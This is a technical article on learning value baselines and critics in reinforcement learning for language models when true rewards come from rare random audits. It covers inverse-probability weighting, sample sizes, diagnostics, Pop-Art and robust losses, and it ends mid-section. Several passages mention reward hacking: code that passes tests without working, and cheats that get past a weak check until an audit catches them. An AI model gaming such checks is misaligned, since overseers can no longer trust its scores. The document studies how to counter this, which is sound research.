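# Learning value baselines and critics from rare, large audited rewards

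## Training on rewards that are checked only now and then

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Developers of language models use it after an earlier stage of training on large amounts of text, to improve a model's reasoning and to fit its behavior to what people want. The method needs a reward for every output, and trustworthy rewards are often expensive. Running a few tests on a piece of code costs almost nothing, yet code can pass those tests without doing its job. An expert who reads the code for an hour can judge it much better, but no expert can read the hundreds of thousands of outputs that a training run may produce.

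One response is to send a small random share of the outputs to the expert and scale up the resulting verdicts so that the reward stays correct on average. Such a check is an *audit*, a trusted but expensive look at an output that reveals its true reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the word in much the same way, for a check that reveals whether a response that passed an automatic checker is correct. Random audits keep costs down, but they give most outputs a zero or an approximate score and a few outputs a very large number. Many training methods also train a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward, and it has to learn from these same numbers.

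### One reward at the end of an output

A language model writes an output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The state sₜ is the prompt plus everything the model has written before token t, and aₜ is the token it then picks. The *policy*, π(aₜ | sₜ), is the probability that the model gives to that token in that state. After the last token, a grader assigns one reward, r, to the whole output, and there are no earlier rewards. Discounting later rewards is common elsewhere in reinforcement learning, but Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers of language models normally do not do this, because they care about the completed output and not about single tokens. The reward still to come from any state sₜ is therefore r.

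Training changes the model's parameters θ so as to raise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r]. Differentiating this looks hard at first, since θ affects which outputs appear and not how the grader scores them. The standard trick is that the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability of an output is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum over tokens, and the result is the *policy gradient*:

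∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ r ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

For each token, the update moves the parameters in the direction that makes the token more likely, in proportion to the reward. The expectation is over outputs that the model writes, so a training program can estimate it by sampling a batch of outputs and averaging.

That estimate is noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a successful output pushes up every token in it, including the poor ones, and a failed output teaches nothing. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, a number b(sₜ) that represents what one could expect in that state anyway:

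∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ (r − b(sₜ)) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

With the baseline b subtracted from the reward, a failure lowers the probability of its tokens, and a success raises the probability of its tokens by less than before. The subtraction doesn't change the average gradient as long as b doesn't depend on the token being judged, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the policy's choices in a given state. The baseline can be as crude as the average reward in the batch, or it can be computed from the rewards of other outputs to the same prompt.

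A more refined baseline is the *value* of the state, the expected final reward given what the model has written so far under its current policy:

V(s) = E[ r | s ]

The value also gives a precise meaning to the question of whether a particular token was a good choice. The *advantage* of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in that state. Adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new text, so the advantage is just a change in value:

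A(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For the last token, the reward r takes the place of V(sₜ₊₁). Suppose a half-written proof has a 30% chance of ending up correct, and the next few words commit it to an approach that works half the time. Those words have an advantage of 0.2, whatever happens later. Lambert notes that weighting the policy gradient by the advantage in theory gives the lowest possible variance, "if it can be computed accurately."

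Nobody can compute it exactly, because the value of a half-finished text is unknown. This is the job of the critic. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, the critic is an additional copy of the language model that outputs a number at each token instead of a next word. Its prediction is V̂(s), and in the simplest version it learns by minimizing the squared distance to the reward that the output eventually received:

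L = E[ (V̂(sₜ) − r)² ]

Squared error is a natural loss for the critic because the prediction that minimizes it is the average of the targets. If 30% of the outputs that pass through a state end in success, the best prediction there is 0.3, even though no single output has a reward of 0.3. In principle, the critic can therefore learn from noisy targets, as long as they are right on average and there are enough of them.

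A trained critic can be turned into an advantage estimate in two ways. The first uses the critic only as a baseline, which gives r − V̂(sₜ). The second, *bootstrapping*, uses the critic's prediction at a later state in place of the reward that followed. Generalized advantage estimation, which Lambert describes as the canonical choice in modern systems, blends the two.

### Filling in the missing rewards

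All of this assumes that r is available for every output. Suppose instead that a program tosses a biased coin for each one. Let Z be 1 if the coin sends the output to an audit and 0 if it does not, and let p be the known probability of an audit. The simplest substitute for the true reward is the *zero-filled reward*:

Zr/p

Unaudited outputs get a reward of zero, and audited outputs get their true reward divided by p, the probability of being audited. If one output in a hundred is audited, each audited reward is multiplied by 100 to represent that output and 99 unaudited ones. This division is called *inverse-probability weighting*.

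Often a cheap score exists as well, from a test suite, say, or from another language model acting as judge. Call this the *proxy reward*, m. It is available for every output but may be wrong. The *proxy-filled reward* starts from m and adds a weighted correction whenever an audit happens:

m + (Z/p)(r − m)

To see that both are correct on average, fix an output, so that r and m are plain numbers and only the coin is random. The average of Z is p. Hence

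E[ Zr/p ] = (p/p) r = r

E[ m + (Z/p)(r − m) ] = m + (r − m) = r

In the second line m cancels, so the result holds however bad the proxy is. The proxy's quality does affect the variance. For a fixed output, the coin adds a variance of (r − m)²(1 − p)/p, which is zero when the proxy is right and large when it is wrong. The zero-filled reward is the special case where the proxy scores every output as 0, and so is wrong on every success.

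Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, apply the proxy-filled formula to a related problem: estimating how often an AI agent succeeds when an unreliable AI judge scores every attempt and humans label a random few. They credit the underlying method to 1994 work by Robins and colleagues. The usual fix measures the judge's two error rates once and uses them to correct every agent's score. On their semi-synthetic benchmark of four agents, this fix was off by as much as 0.245, while the formula with random audits kept the largest bias below 0.003. This is good evidence that the correction works for estimating an average, but training is more demanding because the corrected scores also have to steer a model.

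Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do train on the proxy-filled reward in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*. They study tasks in which a weak automatic check gives a passing answer the reward a, while a stronger check catches answers that passed by cheating. In one of their designs, the proxy is a, and a caught cheat receives a + (c − a)/p, where p is the probability that a cheat is caught and c is the average reward that the designers want cheating to earn. With a = 1.2, c = −0.8 and p = 0.28, an uncaught cheat keeps its 1.2 and a caught one receives −5.94, so cheating earns −0.8 on average.

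### What the proof requires

The two-line proof is short, but it leans on several conditions, and each can fail in practice.

The audit probability must be above zero for every output, and the training program must use its correct value. If audits never reach some kind of output, the formula has no nonzero probability to divide by, and wrong proxy scores for those outputs stay uncorrected. If the true audit rate is 0.5% but the formula divides by 1%, zero-filled rewards come out at half their proper size. In Ameur and colleagues' version, the probability can vary between outputs depending on what is visible about them, including the judge's verdict, as long as it never falls below a fixed minimum and the rule is set before the audits start.

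The audits must also be correct, because inverse-probability weighting preserves the expert's mistakes. If 30% of outputs deserve a reward of 1 and the expert wrongly passes one in ten of the others, the average reward is 0.37 instead of 0.30. Li and colleagues assume the strong check is reliable, and they warn that a check with blind spots would push the model toward those blind spots. Moya and colleagues also say that inaccurate labels can weaken their audit-based correction.

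Finally, the coin must be independent of the true reward, given the output. A random number generator meets this condition, but the process around it may break it. Suppose the expert gives up on half of the correct outputs in the audit because correctness is hard to confirm, and the program records these as never audited. The average zero-filled reward then falls from 0.3 to 0.15, even though the coin itself was fair. The proxy can cause a similar problem if it is a model trained on the same audit results that are later used to correct it. Ameur and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data and scoring each part with a model fitted to the rest.

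### Where the idea comes from

The division by p comes from survey statistics. If a survey deliberately samples some households more often than others, a plain average of the answers over-represents those households. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) gave a general method for handling unequal selection probabilities, which divides each sampled value by its probability of entering the sample and adds up the results. The zero-filled reward is one term of that sum. A 2023 review in the *Survey Statistician* counts the paper among the field's seminal works.

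In AI safety, the idea of showing a learner its reward only some of the time goes back to an essay on semi-supervised reinforcement learning that Paul Christiano posted on his AI control blog in May 2016. The learner in the essay sees the reward on a random fraction of its episodes (complete attempts at a task) but must do well on all of them. A month later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, took up the idea and acknowledged drawing heavily on the essay. As a very simple first experiment, it proposed revealing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and checking whether learning is nearly as fast as when every reward is visible. It also suggested combining a few evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy, which is the situation the proxy-filled reward addresses.

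Another of Christiano's essays, *human in the counterfactual loop*, describes a system that consults a human far less often, with a probability of, say, 0.001% for each decision. In every case, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would have answered. Rates near one in a hundred are less unusual. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. However, that feedback consisted of comparisons between pairs of short clips, not rewards scaled up to account for the audit probability.

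### A running example

Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the model succeeds on 30% of its outputs to a given prompt, and the audit probability is 0.01. The value at the start of an output is then 0.3. The table gives the zero-filled reward in each case, before and after subtracting that value as a baseline.

| Output | Audited? | Share of outputs | Zero-filled reward | Reward minus 0.3 |
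|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | 0.3% | 100 | 99.7 |
| Correct | No | 29.7% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | Yes | 0.7% | 0 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | No | 69.3% | 0 | −0.3 |

The reward is 100 on 0.3% of outputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.3, the same as the true reward's. Its variance is 29.91, about 140 times the true reward's variance of 0.21. A batch of 1,000 outputs contains ten audits on average, three of which find a correct output. About one batch in twenty contains no audited success, so its rewards are all 0, just as they would be if the model always failed.

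A proxy helps, but it does not remove the large values. Suppose a proxy check accepts every correct output, along with some wrong outputs that make up 10% of all outputs. The proxy-filled reward equals the true reward on the other 90%. On the wrongly accepted outputs, it is 1 without an audit and −99 with one. The average is still 0.3 and the variance falls to about 10, but the critic still trains on rare, large rewards, which are now −99 instead of 100.

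The last column of the table shows what happens to a correct output in training. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred it receives −0.3, and the update makes its tokens less likely, just as it would for a wrong output. The other time it receives 99.7. The average is 0.7, exactly what full auditing would give, which is consistent with the unbiasedness argument.

The table uses the true value of 0.3, but a real training run has only a critic's estimate, learned from the same rewards of 0 and 100. If the estimate is used only as a baseline, a bad one adds noise to the update without changing its average. With bootstrapping, the estimate is used in place of the reward, so an error in it can bias the update even though the reward is unbiased.

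## How many audits a critic needs before it can predict anything

A critic can be wrong because training failed to find the best predictions for its data, or because it has too little data to determine the true values. Even a critic that minimizes its loss perfectly can have the second problem, so we can use its error to measure how much rare audits hurt prediction, apart from any difficulty with optimization.

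### The right target with far more noise

Write Y for the zero-filled reward Zr/p that serves as the critic's target in a state with value V. For any prediction v, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[ (v − Y)² ] = (v − V)² + Var(Y)

The prediction affects only the first part, which is smallest at v = V, so random audits leave the critic's goal where it was. The second part determines how much data it takes to get there. Since Z is 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the coin is independent of r, so

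E[Y²] = E[Zr²]/p² = E[r²]/p

Var(Y) = E[r²]/p − V²

With p = 0.01, the variance is 0.3/0.01 − 0.09 = 29.91, as in the running example. Using that example's proxy, which is wrong on 10% of outputs, reduces the variance to 0.21 + 0.1 × 99 = 10.11.

Suppose the critic estimates the value of a single prompt by averaging the targets from n outputs. The standard error is the square root of Var(Y)/n. A standard error of 0.1 is a modest goal when the true value is 0.3, and this is what it takes:

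| Target | Variance | Outputs needed | Audits among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, every output audited | 0.21 | 21 | 21 |
| Zero-filled reward | 29.91 | about 3,000 | 30 |
| Proxy-filled reward | 10.11 | about 1,000 | 10 |

The last column is less alarming than the one before it. The zero-filled reward is only slightly less informative per audit than full auditing, and a decent proxy makes each audit more informative. Ameur and colleagues note that the proxy-filled formula has the lowest possible large-sample variance for a given audit design, provided the proxy converges to the average true outcome given what is visible. If nothing about an output indicates its quality, that limit is 21 audits here, so no other weighting can do much better than 30. However, the model still has to write 3,000 outputs to collect those 30 audits, and a training run rarely generates that many for one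 prompt.

Harder prompts need more audits. A relative error of one third requires roughly nine audited successes at any success rate, which is about how many the 3,000 outputs contain. If the model succeeds on 1% of its outputs instead of 30%, getting nine audited successes takes about 90,000 outputs and 900 audits.

A single training step provides far fewer audits. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, describes batches of 512 completed attempts. A batch of that size would contain about five audits, and the chance that none of them finds a correct output is 0.997⁵¹², or 21%. With the zero-filled reward, every target in a batch with no audited success is zero. One audited success raises the batch average to 0.20, two to 0.39, and three to 0.59, so no batch average can equal the true average of 0.3. With the proxy-filled reward, 60% of batches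 contain no correction, and their targets average about 0.4 because the proxy accepts too many outputs.

Longer outputs don't reduce the number of audits a critic needs. An output of 1,000 tokens gives the critic 1,000 training examples, but they all share the same final reward, which depends on a single random choice of whether to audit the output.

### Why the usual diagnostics mislead

Developers normally check a critic by watching its loss. Suppose the model succeeds 10% of the time on half of its prompts and 50% of the time on the other half. The average is still 0.3, and the true values have a variance of 0.04. Three simple critics would then have these expected losses:

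| Critic's prediction | Loss with full auditing | Loss with zero-filled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The true value of each prompt | 0.17 | 29.87 |
| 0.3 for every prompt | 0.21 | 29.91 |
| 0 for every prompt | 0.30 | 30.00 |

The perfect critic beats the constant one by 0.04 in both columns, but with zero-filled rewards this gap is too small to see on a loss curve. A single audited success adds about 19 to the average loss of a 512-output batch, so the curve mostly tracks the number of audited successes in each batch. In batches where every target is zero, a critic that always predicts 0 has zero loss. Scoring both critics on the same outputs removes most of this noise, but it would still take about 12,000 outputs, 120 of them audited, for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. With full auditing, 68 outputs would be enough. Dividing all targets by 100 would not help, because the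 gap would shrink along with the noise.

The other common diagnostic is *explained variance*, the share of the variation in the targets that the critic accounts for:

EV = 1 − Var(Y − V̂)/Var(Y)

*Only Relevant Information Matters* (Flet-Berliac and Preux, 2019) explains a closely related measure, in which 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means the critic does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse. That measure has the mean squared error in its numerator, so a constant offset lowers the critic's score. The version above ignores constant offsets, so a critic that overestimates every value by exactly 0.2 scores the same as a perfect one.

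When every output has a score, explained variance is a useful measure of how well a critic predicts. In *T1*, a critic that started without any training of its own had an explained variance of −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. A critic that had first trained for one pass over another set of tasks settled between 0.71 and 0.86. The readings are clearly different, but the two runs also differed in their tasks and rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the early training.

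With rare audits, the same measure shrinks almost to nothing. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive a formula that shows why:

EV = (P_B − P_A)/(P_B + R)

P_B is the variance of the true values between states, P_A is the variance of the critic's errors, and R is the noise in the reward once the state is fixed. A perfect critic has P_A = 0. In the example, P_B is 0.04, so a perfect critic explains 0.04/0.21, or 19%, of the targets' total variance with full auditing and 0.04/29.91, or 0.13%, with zero-filled rewards. The larger denominator under zero-filled rewards also makes bad critics look better. A critic with an explained variance of −33.6 under full auditing would score about −0.24 under zero-filled rewards.

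Rules of thumb based on the size of explained variance therefore stop working here. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) proposes a training method for tool-using models that compares the critic's predictions at different points in an attempt. The method consistently beat ordinary PPO only once explained variance passed 0.60, which no critic could reach on fresh outputs in this setting. The low value is still meaningful when the critic serves only as a baseline, because explained variance then directly measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantages (*Le Critique*, 2026). Even a perfect critic would remove almost none of that variance here.

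Pan and colleagues use only the sign of explained variance. Their algorithm uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the batch average when it is not, and it beat both fixed choices on all four tasks they tried. Since R appears only in the denominator, they argue that the zero threshold remains valid even when rewards are very noisy. That is true of the average over unlimited data, but they acknowledge that they have no guarantee for finite batches, and this gap matters a lot when audits are rare. In the example, a perfect critic would get a positive reading in about 64% of 512-output batches and a zero or negative one in about 15%, while in the other 21% the formula divides zero by zero. A critic that assigned 0.1 and 0.5 to outputs at random would still get a positive reading in about 32% of batches. The algorithm also computes explained variance separately for each prompt.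 With 16 outputs per prompt and a 30% success rate, 95% of these groups would contain only zero rewards.

High explained variance doesn't guarantee that training is going well, even with full rewards. In *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), one variant of PPO had an explained variance above 0.95 on its training batches after its reward had already collapsed. *EasyPPO* (2026) reports a critic whose explained variance stayed positive while performance on a search task declined, and recommends reading such diagnostics alongside task scores. With rare audits, high explained variance on the training batch would be a warning sign, because audits are chosen at random and a critic could explain half of the variance only by memorizing which outputs were audited.

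### Whether bootstrapping can stretch the audits

So far the critic has learned by averaging final rewards, the *Monte Carlo* approach. It can instead bootstrap, as in *temporal-difference (TD) learning*, where it fits its prediction in each state to its own prediction in the next state. It fits only the last state's prediction directly to the reward. For rare events, this can require far less data.

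Suppose an attempt earns a reward only if it passes ten gates in a row. Each gate opens half the time, and a shut gate ends the attempt. The chance of success is 1 in 1,024, so a Monte Carlo estimate of it with a relative error of one third takes about 9,200 attempts. Another method is to start 100 attempts at each gate, record only whether that gate opens, and multiply the ten frequencies. This gives about the same accuracy from 1,000 observed steps, possibly without observing a complete success.

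Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, study *least-squares TD*, which counts how often each state follows each other state in the data and then solves for the values consistent with those counts. They measure error as the variance of the estimate divided by the square of the true value, which suits very small probabilities. They prove that, for a system with n states, this error grows at most like n³ in cases where the Monte Carlo error can grow exponentially. They illustrate this with a particle that moves one step at a time along a line of 20, 40 or 80 positions and tends to get stuck at the ends and in the middle. When they estimated its chance of reaching the far end before the near one, the Monte Carlo error grew exponentially with the length of the line, while the TD error grew more slowly than n³.

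The proof needs three conditions. The data must include enough short paths that start in each state, steps of reasonable probability must connect all the states, and long jumps must be very unlikely. The first condition matters in practice. When Cheng and Weare started the paths where the particle naturally spends its time, few paths began at the rarely visited positions between the traps. The TD error then grew exponentially too, and with 80 positions the method usually failed to produce an estimate.

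In the gate example, success is rare because it takes many ordinary steps, and different attempts pass through the same gates. A text's audit is instead decided by a single coin flip at the very end, so no output is ever partway to one. Cheng and Weare's theory assumes that the reward depends only on the state, so including the coin would require an extra state such as "audited and correct", which a finished text reaches at most 1% of the time. The critic also has nothing to learn about the coin, because its probability p is known. The true rewards of the 99% of outputs that aren't audited are unknown, and the order of their tokens doesn't reveal them.

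*On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) proves how much TD learning gains over Monte Carlo by sharing data between states. In its example, a shop tests 100 versions of a web page, each of which may lead a visitor to the same checkout page. Monte Carlo estimates each version's sales rate separately, while TD learning estimates the chance of a sale at checkout from all visitors together and multiplies it by each version's click rate. As the amount of data grows, the ratio of the TD error to the Monte Carlo error approaches the *inverse trajectory pooling coefficient*. To compute it for a state s, take each state that can follow s, find the fraction of the paths reaching it that came through s, and average these fractions, giving more weight to states that are visited often after s and contribute more noise. The coefficient is small, and TD learning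 gains a lot, when most of these paths come from elsewhere, but it is 1 and TD learning gains nothing when they all come through s.

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out the usual formal description of a language model, in which any later state contains s word for word. A text can therefore reach that later state only by passing through s, so the coefficient is exactly 1. Cheikhi and Russo describe the same effect in their example, where TD learning behaves just like Monte Carlo if the checkout state also records which page the visitor came from.

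### What similar texts can and cannot share

These results assume a table with a separate entry for each state. A critic is a neural network, which gives similar predictions for similar texts, so an audit of one output can improve its predictions for others. This generalization is the main hope for learning from few audits, and it doesn't require bootstrapping. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes on a grid and tested them on combinations of starts and goals not seen in training. Monte Carlo critics, like TD critics, could combine separate pieces of experience. TD critics did somewhat better, but the difference was much smaller than that between small and large networks. Moving boxes is very different from writing text, but the result suggests that a Monte Carlo critic can get most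 of the benefit of generalization.

A critic can estimate a state's value from similar states instead of repeated visits to the same one. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of unfinished answers by averaging the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, giving more weight to those with similar internal representations in the model. With 40 answers per prompt, this was about as accurate as finishing each unfinished answer twice and averaging the two rewards. But all 40 answers had rewards. At an audit probability of 0.01, two thirds of such groups would contain no audits, so there would be no rewards to average.

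*V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) goes further by sharing information between prompts. Its value model takes 256 prompts, each labeled with whether a given model succeeded or failed, and predicts that model's success on a new prompt. On prompts excluded from its training, it ranked a solved prompt above a failed one about 70% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for an ordinary critic and 50% for chance. If 1% of outputs are audited, collecting 256 labels would take about 25,600 outputs, or 50 batches of 512, which is expensive but possible. But the value model was first trained on automatically scored results from hundreds of checkpoints, and scores in that quantity are hardest to get for tasks that need an expert audit. It also predicts success only from the prompt, not from a half-written answer.

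Sharing also spreads the same number of audits over more states. A run of 100,000 outputs yields about 1,000 audits. If each group of states needs 30 audits for a standard error of 0.1, that is enough to estimate the values of about 33 groups, provided the policy hasn't changed much since the audits. If the network represents sound code and code that merely passes its tests similarly, they end up in the same group, and the critic predicts their average value until it has enough audits to distinguish them.

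## What gradient descent does with rare large targets

The sample sizes in the previous section are for a critic that makes perfect use of its data. A real critic learns by gradient descent, in small steps, so the size and order of its errors matter too. PPO critics for language models normally minimize squared error, as *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) describes, and the gradient of squared error is proportional to the error. If the critic in the running example already predicts the correct 0.3, its error is 99.7 on an audited success and 0.3 on every other output. Each success therefore pulls the prediction up about 332 times as strongly as any other output pulls it down, but the downward pulls are about 332 times as frequent, so they cancel exactly on average. Each step uses only one batch, however, and about nine out of ten batches of 32 outputs contain no audited success.

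### The step-size dilemma

The simplest critic is a single number, V̂, for a single prompt. After each output, gradient descent moves it a fraction α, the *step size*, of the way to the target Y:

V̂ ← V̂ + α(Y − V̂)

With α = 0.1, an audited success raises the prediction from 0.3 to 10.27. Each zero reward that follows reduces the prediction by a tenth, so it is back at 0.3 after about 34 outputs. The next audited success comes 333 outputs later on average, and by then the prediction is practically 0. The predictions average 0.3 over a long run but are almost never close to it.

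A smaller step size shrinks the jumps but slows all other learning. The long-run variance of V̂ is Var(Y) × α/(2 − α), which gives the typical errors below.

| Step size | Jump after an audited success | Typical long-run error | Outputs needed to halve an initial error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.97 | 1.25 | 7 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 6,931 |

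A typical error of 0.1 requires a step size of about 0.0007, and the critic then needs about 1,000 outputs to halve an initial error. With full auditing, a step size of 0.09 gives the same accuracy, and the critic needs 7 outputs to halve the error.

Larger batches don't change this. Averaging over 512 outputs allows a step size of 0.29, which halves an error in two steps, but those two steps use 1,024 outputs. With a step size that shrinks over time, the estimate would eventually settle at 0.3 if the true value stayed constant. But the true value changes during training, which is meant to raise the model's success rate.

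### How one spike disturbs other predictions

A real critic makes predictions for many texts with the same weights. Suppose its last layer is linear, so that V̂(x) = w·h(x), where h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute for text x. One step of gradient descent on x changes the prediction for another text x′ by

α (Y − V̂(x)) h(x)·h(x′)

The last factor measures how much the features of the two texts overlap. With a step size of 0.01 and an overlap of 0.2, an unaudited output lowers the other prediction by only 0.0006, while an audited success raises it by 0.2. If the other text belongs to a hard prompt with a true value of 0.1, its prediction triples because of an unrelated audit. The tokens within the audited output make this worse. They all have the target 100, and their features overlap heavily because they come from the same text, so their updates push in much the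 same direction.

If only the last layer learned, these disturbances would cancel over time, as they do for the single number. But the earlier layers also learn, and they are more sensitive to large targets. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the update to these layers is proportional to the error times the last layer's weights, and that both grow in proportion to the targets. Doubling the targets therefore quadruples the update. In a highly nonlinear network, a large update can move the weights to a region where the error is high everywhere, and the small steps that follow may not bring them back.

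The same paper tests this on a toy problem. A network with 16 inputs and three hidden layers of ten units receives an integer between 0 and 1,023 in binary and is trained to output that integer. Every 1,000 samples, the integer is 65,535 instead, which sets all 16 inputs to 1. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared plain gradient descent with two methods that rescale the targets, one of which also protects existing predictions from the rescaling. They picked the best step sizes for each method from a grid between 0.00001 and 1. They then measured the error on each of 5,000 samples before the network trained on it, and repeated this 50 times.

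| Method | Best step size for the network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 10^−3.5 (0.0003) | Error almost flat between spikes |
| Rescaled targets | 10^−2.5 (0.003) | Faster learning, but high error after each spike |
| Rescaled targets, predictions protected | 10^−2.5 (0.003) | Much lower error than the other two |

Plain gradient descent needed a step size ten times smaller to tolerate five spikes, and at that step size it learned almost nothing from the other 4,995 samples. RMSprop, an optimizer that adapts its step sizes to recent gradients, did about as badly. So adaptive optimizers don't obviously solve the problem, and they can also distort the balance between rare and common gradients.

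This is good evidence for the step-size dilemma, but audits differ from the toy problem in an important way because the same text can have a target of 0 or 100, and the right prediction is between the two. In the toy problem, the target 65,535 has its own input, so a good network can learn to output 65,535 for that input and small numbers for the rest.

### Pop-Art

The third method in the experiment is *Pop-Art*, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets." The network learns a normalized prediction g(x) = w·h(x) + k, and the actual prediction is

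V̂(x) = σ g(x) + μ

The "Art" part keeps running estimates of the targets' mean μ and standard deviation σ. After each target Y, it updates them at a rate β:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

The network then trains on (Y − μ)/σ instead of Y. On its own, this has an ugly side effect. Whenever μ and σ change, so does every prediction the critic makes, including those that were correct. That is why the second method had such high errors after each spike. The "Pop" part prevents this by changing the last layer at the same moment:

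w ← (σ_old/σ_new) w

k ← (σ_old k + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new

Substituting these into the formula for V̂(x) gives back exactly the old prediction for every input.

Pop-Art updates μ and σ before it trains the network, so even a target far larger than all earlier ones has a limited effect. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the absolute value of a normalized target can never exceed √((1 − β)/β). With an update rate of β = 0.0001, the limit is about 100. The best rate in their experiment was much faster, at β = 10^−0.5 (about 0.32), which gives a limit of about 1.5. The method that rescales targets without protecting the network's predictions could not use such a fast rate and did best with β = 0.0001.

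Pop-Art also worked on a larger scale, in an agent for 57 Atari games, where it replaced reward clipping. Clipping is a common trick that would turn an audited reward of 100 into 1. The agent did at least as well with Pop-Art as with clipping on 32 of the games. Pop-Art reduced how much the typical gradient size varied between games, from more than six orders of magnitude with neither method to less than two.

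### What rescaling leaves unsolved

Pop-Art's first limit for rare audits is that it rescales targets linearly. In the running example, μ settles around 0.3 and σ around 5.5. An audited success then gets a normalized target of 18.2 and every other output gets −0.05, so the large pull is still 332 times as strong as the small one.

Van Hasselt and colleagues also prove that Pop-Art gives the same predictions as ordinary gradient descent in which only the updates to layers below the last are divided by σ². Pop-Art therefore removes the quadratic growth in the earlier layers, but it has no effect on a critic that consists of a single number, so every entry in the step-size table stays the same for that critic.

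With rare audited rewards, both fast and slow rates β can cause problems. In the toy experiment, the ordinary targets ranged from 0 to 1,023, so σ stayed large between spikes. Zero-filled rewards between audited successes are exactly 0, and at the fast rate of 0.32, fifty of them shrink σ to about 0.004. A good prediction of 0.3 is then about 70 in normalized units while its target is close to 0, so the ordinary outputs now cause the large errors. A minimum value for σ, which van Hasselt and colleagues suggest for numerical reasons, would help if it were well chosen. At the slow rate of 0.0001, the first audited success after a long run of zeros has a normalized size of 100, so the rescaling offers no protection.

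Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, trained an Atari agent partly on recordings of an expert player. The team, which included two of Pop-Art's inventors, tried replacing its own method of handling large rewards with Pop-Art. The agent still learned some games, but its overall performance was significantly worse. They suspect that the expert's recordings put highly rewarding states into the training batches from the start, before Pop-Art's running estimates had adapted, and that the resulting updates may have changed the network's weights catastrophically. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, audited training could have the same problem, because its running estimates have very few large targets to adapt to.

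Better scaling also doesn't increase the number of audits. A critic trained on 3,000 outputs learns from about nine audited successes, with or without Pop-Art.

### Losses that ignore outliers

Statisticians have long used other losses for data with extreme values. The absolute error |V̂ − Y| pulls equally hard whether the target is 0.3 or 99.7 away. The *Huber loss*, which Pohlen and colleagues use, is a compromise:

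½e² if |e| ≤ 1, and |e| − ½ otherwise

where e is the error. Its gradient grows with the error up to a size of 1 and then stays constant. Both losses make training calmer, but they do so by changing what the critic learns.

The absolute error is smallest at the median of the targets. Since 99.7% of the zero-filled rewards are 0, the median is 0, and the best possible critic under this loss predicts that the model always fails. More audits or longer training would only make it more certain. The Huber loss does slightly better. Its pulls balance when

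0.997 V̂ = 0.003 × 1

so V̂ is about 0.003, a hundredth of the true value. Raising the threshold from 1 to some larger number raises the answer in proportion, and it reaches 0.3 only at a threshold of 99.7. At that point every error near the right answer falls in the quadratic part, and the Huber loss is just squared error again. With full auditing none of this would happen, because targets of 0 and 1 never produce an error above 1.

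The proxy-filled reward leads to a subtler failure. In the running example, the true reward averages 0.3 and the proxy reward alone averages 0.4, but a Huber critic would predict 0.398. The loss treats the audits' corrections of −99 as outliers, so the critic learns almost the same value as it would from the uncorrected proxy.

Compressing the targets has a similar effect. Pohlen and colleagues' own method applies a function that behaves like a square root for large values:

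f(Y) = sign(Y)(√(|Y| + 1) − 1) + 0.01Y

"Observe and Look Further" trains the critic on targets passed through a function that compresses large values, and proves that this preserves the right solution when the environment and its rewards are deterministic. Audits are random, so the proof doesn't cover them. If an audit gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.003, the correct value is 0.3. The function turns 100 into about 10, so the critic learns an average compressed target of 0.03, and undoing the compression gives 0.06.

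Critics that predict quantiles of the reward need care for the same reason. *Start Classifying* (2026) mentions DisPPO, which trains a language-model critic by quantile regression. If such a critic averaged 100 evenly spaced quantiles of the zero-filled reward, the highest would be the 99.5% quantile. That quantile is still 0, so the average would be 0 too.

### Turning values into classes

Another family of losses limits the gradient without giving up the average. The idea is to treat the prediction of a value as a classification problem. The critic divides a range of values into bins with centers c₁, c₂ and so on, and outputs a probability qᵢ for each. Its prediction is the average

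V̂ = Σᵢ qᵢcᵢ

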